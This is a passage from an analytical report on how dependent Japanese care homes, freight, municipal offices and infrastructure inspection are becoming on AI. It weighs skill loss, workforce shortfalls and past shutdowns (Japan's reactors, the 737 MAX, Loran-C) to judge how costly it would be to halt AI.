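Generative AI is further from such decisions, partly because offices keep residents' data out of it. Of the 853 local governments with guidelines on its use, 654 let staff enter information from the least sensitive category. Only 59 allowed one of the two restricted categories that can include residents' personal data, and 49 allowed the other. These limits would make a halt easier, because offices can't come to depend on a tool for handling residents' files if staff never enter those files into it, but the limits may not last.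 The ministry noted that some offices had dropped older chatbots because they had moved to generative AI, so they no longer have the simpler tool they might have gone back to.

The case for halting AI is also strongest where it comes closest to making decisions. A fault in a benefits system could leave a family without money for rent, which is far more serious than a mayor being embarrassed by a clumsy speech. If municipalities extend AI from drafting to entitlement checks as their staff shrink, they will be using it for work where faults give the most reason to stop it but stopping is hardest.

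### An office with half the staff

By 2040 a local government office might have fifty clerks where it once had a hundred. They could cope without AI if residents apply online and scripted software files the forms. But if AI reads the letters, checks the claims and drafts the replies, halting it would leave the remaining clerks with the work of up to fifty people who have left. The office could postpone plans and newsletters for months, but it would have to pay benefits on time.

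A 2021 law requires Japanese municipalities to run 20 core tasks, including resident registers, local taxes and child allowances, on software that meets national standards. Competing companies sell this software, so municipalities will not all use the same program. A leading supplier could still add an AI feature to hundreds of offices in one update, along with any fault in it. But common standards would also make it easier for a clerk from one city to help out in another, which was difficult when every office had its own system.

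Few municipalities share even simple automation. Of the 1,788 local governments, 53 jointly use the scripted software that serves Ehime, and another 28 are considering it.

### Inspecting roads, pipes and bridges

Local governments also look after much of Japan's ageing infrastructure. In January 2025 a road collapsed in Yashio, near Tokyo, and MLIT cites the collapse as a reason to speed up repairs. Some municipalities use AI to find damaged road surfaces in images. Software can also mark cracks in photographs of a bridge, or use the age, material and past repairs of buried water pipes to estimate which are likely to leak.

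In each case an engineer still has to judge whether the damage is serious and what to do about it. If the AI were removed, the engineer would have to look through more photographs. A delay of a few weeks would rarely matter, since Japanese road authorities inspect bridges every five years, but a delay of several years could leave the pipe in the worst condition unchecked.

A small town may have no engineer to spare. AI that picks out the 200 images worth checking from 10,000 makes the job possible for one person, perhaps shared with neighbouring towns. Without it, that person would inspect fewer roads or return to fixed rounds, and some damage would go unseen. Robots that inspect sites would deepen the dependence, but most are still only planned. At an exhibition in September 2026, Hitachi presented a virtual model of a nuclear plant that it eventually hopes to combine with inspection robots,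 according to News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*.

### How the services compare with care

The harm a halt would do in the first weeks depends largely on whether the work can wait, whether somebody can do it elsewhere, and whether enough trained people remain.

| Service | Can the work wait? | Can somebody do it elsewhere? | Do trained people remain today? |
|---|---|---|---|
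| Care homes | Minutes or hours for falls, toileting and turning | Only records and planning | Yes, but few to spare |
| Freight | Days for most goods, much less for fresh food and some medicines | Partly, by rail, ship or another haulier | Yes, and trucks in the Japanese trials carry a driver |
| Municipal offices | Weeks for most drafting, days for payments | Most desk work, given access to the files | Yes, though fewer each year |
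| Infrastructure inspection | Weeks or months | Images yes, site visits no | Too few in some towns |

Care comes out worst on the first two points, and planning will not change that much, because a resident who has fallen needs a person in the room. Freight and office work have more slack, but it can shrink. A supermarket that keeps two days of stock, for example, can go only two days without a delivery. Rail is the obvious substitute for long-distance trucks, but rail container freight fell from 18.4 billion tonne-kilometres in fiscal 2019 to 16.4 billion in fiscal 2024, partly because natural disasters repeatedly closed lines and customers lost confidence.

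A city can get help from elsewhere only if other places have workers to spare. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese think tank, forecast in 2023 that every prefecture except Tokyo would face a severe labour shortage by 2040, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Japan to Face Labor Shortage of 11 Million by 2040*. The forecast assumed that demand for labour would stay at its current level, so it gives little indication of how far prices, automation or a smaller population would close the gap. If it is roughly right, a city in northern Hokkaido that lost its AI would have to seek clerks and drivers from neighbours that were also short of them.

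## How the ability to work without AI is lost

Most of Japan's care workers, truck drivers and municipal clerks could still do their jobs without AI today. That could change in three ways: people forget skills they no longer use, organisations stop teaching people to work without AI, and experienced workers retire with nobody to take their place. Training can reverse the first two losses, though it may take years. Replacing retired workers also requires new recruits, who are harder to find in a country with a shrinking workforce.

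### Flying without the autopilot

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first set out the problem of fading skills in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that machines meant to improve human performance can weaken their users' abilities, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. This matters most in an emergency, because an automatic system tends to hand back control when something unusual has happened, and a person with little recent practice must then take over. In 2009 the automatic system on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew over the Atlantic after detecting faulty airspeed readings. The aircraft stalled and crashed, and investigators listed the absence of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes.

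Some skills fade much more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer switched off.

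The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 completed that part of the test without a significant error. When the researchers made the altimeter misread, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, so actively following what the computer does may help preserve the skill.

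Each pilot took the test only once, so the study cannot show how far anyone's skills had declined. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization was more pessimistic about hand-flying and found many pilots deficient in the basics. Training may explain the difference. All 16 pilots in the simulator had practised hand-flying extensively early in their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who learn it less thoroughly.

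In a care home, a worker who did night rounds for ten years before the sensors arrived will probably remember how to turn a resident in bed, but may have become slower at judging which of sixty sleeping residents to visit first. A recruit who has only ever answered sensor alerts would have to learn to make that judgment for the first time.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI and fading skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three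 months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

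Whether AI caused the drop is much less clear. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without an algorithm than the same people would have made had they never used it. Measuring that requires similar doctors who worked through the same months without any AI, and the Polish study had none. Several other things changed at the same time:

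- **Workload.** The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more.
- **Patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences may have affected it.
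- **Time spent looking.** The study had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because it could strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

The later examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, which is also below the earlier rate, though that difference could be chance. If it isn't, either the AI made up for only part of the doctors' lost skill, or something else made adenomas harder to find that winter.

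*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises the further objection that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, these growths are so rare that the study could not rule out a fall of almost half.

A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less reliable measure than counting those in which they found an adenoma.

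| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. The trial could have missed a moderate decline, and the less experienced doctors may have kept improving because they were still learning. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

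If that is right, it is good news for anyone planning a halt, because withdrawing AI would resemble the Norwegian trial, in which the AI was completely unavailable. The doctors in Poland may have become less attentive without losing their skill, and their attention could return within weeks.

Randomised experiments show that performance can drop right after AI help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading, and found that those who had briefly used AI then did worse on their own and gave up more easily. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such short experiments do not establish lasting skill loss. No study has yet shown that experienced workers permanently lose a skill because they used AI.

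### How organisations stop passing on the work

An organisation can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, when the people who have it leave. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how AI can hide this loss until something breaks. In its main example, software development, AI produces code that looks good, so managers conclude that it has replaced the programmers' ability as well as their output. They hire fewer people and rely more on an outside AI supplier. The remaining programmers spend more time checking code, and fewer beginners learn the trade from them. When this happens across many companies, the industry becomes less able to cope with failure.

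Rohde calls the managers' mistake "capability masking" and the slower loss that follows it "capability erosion." The paper reviews existing research without adding new data, and most of its evidence concerns software. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has become much better at programming since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to today's tools, but the trial still shows that even experts can misjudge how AI affects their work.

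Better AI does not remove the problem. If AI can do the work, managers need fewer people for it and have even less reason to train beginners. The organisation could then lose its ability to work without AI even though nobody was wrong about what the AI can do, because managers judged a long interruption too unlikely to prepare for.

In an ageing society, this loss can be even harder to see because it can happen without a decision that somebody could question. A software company that chooses to stop hiring beginners has nobody to learn what its older staff know, but a care home can end up in the same position because nobody applies.

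Much of that knowledge is never written down. A night worker with twenty years' experience may know that one resident always gets up at three and that another will not ring the bell even when in pain. Once sensors alert staff to both, the worker has little reason to tell anyone. If that worker retires and the home later switches off the sensors, the new staff will have to discover these habits for themselves, possibly only after a resident has fallen.

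### A model of irreversible dependence

Could a skill fade so far that people cannot get it back? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model in which this can happen. It follows two quantities over time. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes according to this equation:

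dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already know something (H). Learning slows as they approach full competence (1 − H). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning, for instance through formal education. The second part is forgetting, which occurs at rate β and increases with delegation.

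A second equation describes how people decide to delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. When K is higher than people's skill, H, they delegate more, and γ sets how fast. People also copy each other, so delegation rises with its average level, D̄, and δ sets the strength of this effect. The two equations can form a feedback loop, because people who delegate lose skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

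Park and colleagues simulated 100 people using AI at different levels of capability, K. When K was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85, and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. They call the point of steepest decline K* and put it at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. The equations have no sudden drop at 0.85, because full competence remains stable for any K below 1. The drop appears in the simulation because random variation pushes some people past a tipping point.

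Recovery is slow because learning depends on existing skill. Suppose nobody has any skill left and all AI is switched off, so H and D are both zero. With the model's α of 0.05, capability grows by only 0.0005 per unit of time. At an H of 0.5, it would grow about 25 times faster. Solving the equation shows that H takes about 92 units of time to rise from zero to 0.5, and more than half of that time is spent reaching 0.1.

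That is slow, but much faster than Park and colleagues suggest. They write that the same recovery takes about 2,000 units and that a society could need centuries. Elsewhere they give a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches their equation if people start with a capability of 0.01. The model has no fixed unit of time, so 92 units is less than two years if a unit is a week, and nearly eight years if it is a month.

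Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its predicted threshold, K*, which they describe as a hypothesis. Even the decay rates have weak support, because each comes from a single observed decline. The rate for medicine is based on the Polish endoscopists, so it assumes AI caused their whole decline. The rate for aviation treats a 38 percent failure rate on a task as a 38 percent loss of capability. The same share of pilots flew a wrong heading in the 747 simulator, but they had no earlier test for comparison.

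It is also unclear how K applies to care. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores by expert scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023. These tests don't cover physical tasks such as helping someone out of bed, so K for most hands-on care must be far lower.

In the model, people learn a job faster when someone around them can already do it, and this is its most useful point for care homes. A home with even one experienced night worker can train others faster than a home with none. But the model keeps its population at 100 by replacing each person who leaves, and Japan's care homes cannot count on finding replacements.

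### Why training cannot replace missing workers

If ten care workers have forgotten how to do a night round, a home can retrain them. If five have retired and nobody has applied for their jobs, a training course does not help. The time a service needs to recover from a lasting halt then depends on how quickly it can gain people:

recovery time = extra workers needed ÷ (workers who join each year − workers who leave each year)

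Suppose the care homes in one town need 60 more workers after a halt. If they hire 50 people a year and lose 40, they gain ten a year and fill the gap in six years. If they hire 40 and lose 50, the gap grows by ten each year.

Japan as a whole could need up to 540,000 extra workers if it met its 2040 goal for saving labour in care entirely through AI. The table shows how long adding that many would take.

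| Net gain in care workers a year | Time to add 540,000 |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 9 years |
| 32,000 (the pace the health ministry's plans require) | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 54 years |
| None, or a loss | Never |

The number of care workers in Japan fell by roughly 28,000 between 2022 and 2023, which puts the latest change in the workforce in the bottom row. If the number kept falling, Japan would never replace the AI with people, but one year's decline doesn't establish a trend.

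Even a growing workforce may not grow enough, because more people leave each year as it gets larger. Suppose Japan had 2.18 million care workers when the halt began and needed 2.72 million. At the current rate, 15.7 percent leave their jobs each year, which would be about 342,000 people in the first year. If employers hired 400,000 a year, the workforce would grow by 58,000 that year and by less each year after. Once it reached about 2.55 million, 400,000 would leave every year and growth would stop, about 170,000 workers short.

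A shrinking population makes this harder. Japan expects its working-age population to fall by about 17 percent between 2020 and 2040. If the same share of people chose care work each year, the number of recruits would also fall by about 17 percent. If they stayed in the job as long as care workers do now, the care workforce would eventually shrink by the same proportion.

These calculations assume that people keep joining and leaving at the same rates, but a government could change both rates by paying care workers more. Current dependence is also very small. The few homes using Japan's relaxed staffing rule would probably need fewer than a hundred extra workers in total, which a sector of two million could easily find, whatever the national trend.

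### Could displaced workers fill the gap?

The calculation also assumes that care services can recruit only at their usual pace, but in an emergency they could draw people from shops, offices and factories. A country with too few workers overall can still staff its most urgent services if it accepts shortages elsewhere.

AI might make this easier by displacing people from other jobs. If it put 2% of Japan's 62 million working-age people out of work by 2040, about 1.2 million people would be available. A little over two in five of them would have to move into care to fill the whole gap of 540,000 workers. That is a large share, but the gap assumes that AI had taken over a fifth of all care work. If it had taken over less, fewer people would have to move.

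Whether there would be displaced workers to call on depends on why employers adopted AI. An insurance company that replaces its clerks with software creates a reserve of workers, at least while the software keeps running, but a town hall that uses software because nobody applied for the clerk's job does not. The more closely a country fits the demographic dependence argument, in which AI fills jobs that would otherwise be empty, the fewer displaced workers it will have.

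People who lose their jobs do not automatically move to where they are needed. In March 2026 the manufacturer Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help with a labour shortage, citing more than 400,000 open manufacturing jobs. Yet 7.6 million Americans were unemployed the month before, as Rohde points out. Some lived in the wrong place, and others lacked the skills or could not accept the pay. A former clerk in Tokyo may be unwilling to move to Hokkaido for night shifts, especially if the halt might end in three months. Displaced workers also grow older, so a clerk who loses a job at 58 in 2030 will be 68 in 2040.

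Care homes could put new staff to work sooner than employers whose jobs take years to learn. IATA's *US Pilot Demographics Could Challenge Long-Term Growth* (2026) warns that retirements and high training costs are tightening the supply of American pilots, and an airline can't fill that gap with former clerks. A care home could soon have former clerks serving meals and making beds, though they would need longer before they could safely lift a frail resident or run a night shift alone.

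Former care workers would be useful sooner. At current turnover, more than 300,000 people leave a care job in Japan each year, though some only move to another care employer. A small study of pilots suggests that care workers who left recently would remember much of the work. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots, some of whom had not flown for up to two years, and found that those away longest were only slightly slower at gathering and combining information. Knowledge of the automated systems seemed to be among the things that faded most, but a care worker returning to a home without AI would not need that. Persuading former workers to return would be harder, since they may have left because of the pay or a bad back.

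## What happened when countries shut down infrastructure they relied on

Countries have stopped using reactors, aircraft and telephone equipment that they relied on, though none has yet removed AI from a whole service and returned the work to people. Their experience is a test of the last two steps in the dependence argument, which are that a halt harms people at once and that governments refuse to order one because they foresee the harm.

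### How Japan's reactors stopped

Before March 2011 Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which produced about 30 percent of its electricity. On March 11 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. By May 2012, none of the country's reactors were running.

No single order stopped them all. On May 6, 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area prone to earthquakes, to close it, and stressed that this was an exception. Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues (2014), in *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months after March 11th 2011*, a Cambridge study with funding from the French nuclear company AREVA, describe what happened next. Every Japanese reactor had to stop after 13 months of operation for about two months of refuelling and maintenance, and the governor of the prefecture could block it from starting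 again. After Hamaoka closed, governors did so all over the country. By July 2011 only 16 reactors were still running. The last, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, shut down on May 5, 2012, which left Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years, according to Quintana (2012), in *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?*

The refusal step assumes that a government has to order a halt and will be afraid to. In Japan, reactors that had stopped needed permission to restart, so local politicians could bring about a national shutdown by withholding consent. Most AI systems, however, keep running until somebody stops them.

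### What replaced nuclear power

The first weeks were the worst. From March 14 to 28, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) cut power to districts around the capital in turn. The earthquake and tsunami had knocked out nearly 30 percent of its generating capacity, and almost half of that loss was at gas, oil and coal plants. The government resorted to these blackouts because it had no time to arrange anything else, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Immediate Supply-Demand Stabilization Measures* (2011).

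By mid-July TEPCO had recovered about 11 gigawatts. Most came from repairing three damaged power stations, and some came from emergency generators and Yokosuka, an old station that had been idle since April 2010. Haarscher and colleagues think that running existing gas and oil plants for longer mattered even more. These plants had run mainly in the daytime, unlike reactors and coal plants, which had run day and night, so they could run for many more hours. Across Japan, thermal power rose from 58 percent of generation in 2010 to 83 percent at the end of 2011.

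TEPCO had this reserve because it was a regional monopoly that could not borrow much power from its neighbours, not because of concerns about nuclear safety. Eastern and western Japan use different electrical frequencies, and in 2011 the converters between them could carry only about one gigawatt. The government also accepted other risks to get more capacity. It let thermal plants postpone their regular inspections for up to a year and waived environmental assessments for emergency generators.

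Running plants for longer hours could not help meet demand on hot afternoons, when every available plant was already working. In July 2011 the government forecast that, with no reactors, the next summer's peak demand would exceed supply by 16.6 gigawatts, or about 9 percent. It had already ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their daytime use by 15 percent and asked households to do the same. Demand there fell by more than 10 percent. Some of the drop came from factories producing less, but people also changed their habits. Research cited in *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the average air-conditioner setting in those regions rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

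The first complete shutdown lasted only about two months. Kansai Electric, which serves Osaka, had relied on reactors for more than 40 percent of its power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda argued in June 2012 that the utility's region would be 15 percent short of electricity in a hot summer, and that restarting two reactors at the Ohi plant would cut the gap to under 1 percent. He said "Japanese society cannot survive" if the reactors stayed off. The government announced the restart on June 16, despite huge demonstrations against it.

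Noda's decision is the clearest example in these cases of a government ending a shutdown because it feared the harm. He had said in 2012 that Japan could not survive such a shutdown. But the Ohi reactors stopped again for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then went almost two years without nuclear power, including the whole summer of 2014. This was expensive and inconvenient, but there was no repeat of the 2011 blackouts. By then utilities had more thermal plants available, and customers had bought efficient lights and changed their routines.

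### What the shutdown cost in money

In 2011 Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing the country's nuclear power with gas or oil would add about 3 trillion yen a year to fuel costs. It multiplied the 274.5 billion kilowatt-hours that reactors used to supply by an extra cost of 11.5 yen per kilowatt-hour. Japan's electricity bills came to about 15 trillion yen a year, so passing on the whole amount would have raised them by a fifth.

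The ministry went on using much the same method for years, and the Renewable Energy Institute's *A Comparative Analysis of the Government's Estimate* (2016) disputes the results. For fiscal 2015 the government put the extra fuel cost at 1.8 trillion yen, assuming that thermal plants were replacing 266 billion kilowatt-hours. The institute, which campaigns for renewable energy, found that thermal generation had risen by only 127 billion kilowatt-hours since 2010, because people used less electricity and solar power had grown. It put the increase in fuel costs at 0.9 trillion yen.

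The true amount of extra fuel probably lies between the two estimates. The institute's figure leaves out fuel that Japan could have saved, because some of the solar panels and efficient lights would have been installed anyway and would have cut gas use further with the reactors running. Its comparison with 2010 also mixes the effect of the shutdown with changes in the price of fuel. The government's figure is too high, since some of the power saving happened only because the reactors were off.

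Customers did not pay the full cost immediately. TEPCO raised prices for large commercial users by 17 percent in April 2012, but it needed government approval to charge households more. According to He and Tanaka, electricity prices rose by an average of only 5 to 6 percent a year.

### How many people died from using less electricity

The shutdown also seems to have killed people, though researchers disagree about how many and why. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that when electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,500.

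Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping Japan's reactors after the Fukushima accident contributed to more deaths, through higher electricity prices, than the accident itself. The abstract of the later journal version omits this comparison, although the article still makes it. The comparison is a poor test of whether Japan was right to stop the reactors, because doing so could only prevent another accident, not the deaths Fukushima had already caused. The deaths from the shutdown should instead be weighed against the chance of another accident and the number of people it would have killed. Neidell and colleagues did not estimate either.

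In a study, He and Tanaka estimated a much larger toll, about 7,710 early deaths a year. The government had set different power-saving targets for different regions, depending largely on how much each had relied on nuclear power. They compared how many more people died in extreme temperatures in regions with higher targets than in regions with lower ones. The danger was greatest in summer, because people had switched off their air conditioners as the government had asked. The news outlet Context reported that most of the dead were elderly.

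The two studies conflict on summer deaths. Neidell and colleagues found that high prices raised deaths in winter but not in summer. One explanation, from He and Tanaka, is that prices account for only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and public appeals and social pressure account for most of the rest. A study of prices alone would miss people who put up with the heat out of a sense of duty. That is plausible, but their own estimate may include effects of the earthquake. The regions with power-saving targets in 2011 included those the earthquake hit, where grief, damaged homes and disrupted medical care could have left older people less able to stand the heat. The evidence that power saving killed people is fairly strong, but the figure of 7,710 deaths is much less certain.

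Even if that figure is right, it amounts to about 0.6 percent of the deaths in Japan each year. Few families could have known that an elderly relative who died in August would have lived with the air conditioner on, and these estimates appeared years after the decisions. But voters had seen the explosions at Fukushima on television. The danger that prompted the shutdown was therefore much easier to see than the harm the shutdown caused, which made it easier for politicians to keep the reactors off.

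### Fifteen years of restarts

The first two reactors restarted under new safety rules in August and October 2015. By 2026, 15 had restarted, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Another 18 could in principle run but have not restarted, and owners have retired the rest. Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) reports that nuclear plants generated 101 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That is a little over a third of what they produced before the accident.

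Safety work has cost between $700 million and $1 billion per reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, an industry source. Operators have also had to satisfy a stricter regulator and win over local governments. TEPCO restarted its first reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in January 2026, after nearly 14 years. In November it delayed restarting a second one there because of a construction problem (Paraskova 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

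The owner of Hamaoka, the plant that Kan had singled out, turned out to have falsified earthquake data. In September 2026, it withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview by Nippon.com. Without the shutdown, those reactors might still have been running, with their safety judged on false data.

Japan has meanwhile come to depend on gas and oil. It restarted the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant during a global oil crisis (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20 percent of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from 9 percent in 2024. That would take up to 30 working reactors, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity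 generation* (2026).

Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and has found restarting them much harder. People who worry about dependence fear the opposite problem, that a country will be unable to stop. If AI were halted briefly to fix a fault, regulators and the public would probably ask for more than the fix before it resumed.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

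On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases, software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore followed on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that day that it saw no basis for doing so, and Canada was also waiting for more evidence. Both grounded the plane on March 13, after satellite tracking data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Fortune (2019) reported that the last MAX carrying passengers, on a Southwest flight from California, landed in Newark that evening.

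China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, even though its airlines had more of them than any other country's. The MAX made up only about 3 percent of the main fleets of the three US airlines that flew it, according to Bloomberg's *American Air, Southwest Rush to Fill Gaps as 737 Max Parked* (2019). Dependence therefore seems unlikely to explain the American delay. A likelier reason is that the FAA had certified the aircraft and Boeing is one of the country's largest exporters. AI regulators may face the same conflict of interest wherever the developer is a national champion, regardless of how old the population is.

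Airlines coped according to how many spare aircraft they had:

| Airline | Daily flights by the MAX | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United | 40 of 4,800 | Used spare aircraft and rebooked some passengers |
| American | 85 of 6,700 | Cancelled about 90 flights a day |
| Southwest | More than 200 | Cancelled about 150 a day and covered the rest with its other 750 aircraft |

After the 737 MAX was grounded, American Airlines cancelled slightly more flights than its MAX jets had flown, but not always the same ones. Most of its MAX flights had gone in or out of Miami. Managers moved other aircraft onto the most important routes and spread the cancellations across the network (Rucinski and Lampert, 2019, *With 737 MAX grounded, airlines face daily scheduling challenges*).

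The timing of the grounding helped because March is a quiet month for air travel, and a consultant told Reuters that the small number of MAX jets in service was limiting the damage, according to RTÉ. Aircraft were available to lease because several airlines had recently gone bankrupt, but Aviation Week's *Airlines count the cost of 737 Max grounding* reported that rental prices were rising and that some aircraft had the wrong layout. Most airlines at first arranged cover only until mid-July. As the grounding continued, American and Southwest were cancelling a combined 275 flights a day, according to The Economist's *Airlines may be underestimating the cost of the 737 MAX groundings*, and both hoped to be back to normal in August 2019.

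The FAA did not clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again until November 2020, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. Boeing's direct costs were roughly $20 billion. The last months of the grounding hurt airlines less than they otherwise would have, because the pandemic had left them with far more aircraft than they needed.

Airlines could also fall back on older 737s. These do not have the software that caused the crashes, according to Quartz's *How will airlines work around the Boeing 737 Max groundings?*, and the pilots who flew the MAX could fly them too. The grounding was therefore like withdrawing one faulty AI model while its predecessor stays in use. If Boeing had put the same software into every 737, the airlines would have lost most of their substitutes along with the MAX.

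The MAX had been in service for less than two years when regulators grounded it in 2019, and thousands more were on order. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 of these aircraft the next day. The MAX 9 made up about a fifth of Alaska's fleet, and the airline had to cancel well over a hundred flights a day for most of the three weeks that the inspections took. The FAA acted faster than in 2019 even though one major airline depended on the aircraft much more heavily. This was probably due in part to memories of 2019, and in part to the fact that a hole in the side of an aircraft could not be blamed on pilot error.

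### The backup for GPS that the United States closed

Nobody has ever switched off the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellites that receivers use to work out their location. Telephone networks, power grids and banks also use the very precise time carried by the signals to synchronize their equipment. The United States did close a possible replacement, Loran-C, an older navigation system that used powerful radio transmitters on the ground. Loran-C was much less accurate than GPS, but its signals were far stronger and therefore much harder to jam.

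The US Coast Guard stopped transmitting Loran-C radio navigation signals on February 8, 2010, when few ships or aircraft still used them. The government expected to save $190 million over five years.

In a 2019 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. One day's loss at that rate would pay for 26 years of Loran-C. The daily loss could be 50% higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS to guide planting.

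That makes the closure look worse than it was. Loran-C as it stood in 2010 would have prevented only part of the loss, because most phone masts, tractors and delivery vans had no receiver for it. A useful backup would have needed an upgraded signal, and companies would have had to buy equipment they expected never to use. Backups for AI have the same limit. An old records system kept on a server does little for a care home if none of its staff can log in.

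Congress tried to reverse course in 2018 by requiring the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing by the end of 2020, provided Congress funded it. Congress did not supply the money, and the deadline passed. The department tested 11 technologies and reported in January 2021 that no single one would meet every need. In March 2025, 15 years after the closure, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into what might complement GPS. Britain ended a trial of eLoran, an improved version of Loran, in 2015, then decided in 2025 to spend about £70 million on developing a new eLoran system.

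In April 2024 the Finnish airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, a small airport in Estonia, for a month after GPS interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back. Most airports have ground equipment that can guide aircraft in without satellites, but Finnair's approach to Tartu depended on GPS and had no backup. The airport introduced another approach that used radio beacons, and flights resumed in June. This took only weeks because the beacons and the pilots' training already existed.

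Governments and managers are tempted to close a fallback because it costs money every year, while the loss it prevents may never happen. A care home that pays a third night worker in case the sensors fail faces the same choice as the Coast Guard did in 2010, except that the care home may not be able to hire the worker back after cutting the job.

### Britain's slow removal of Huawei

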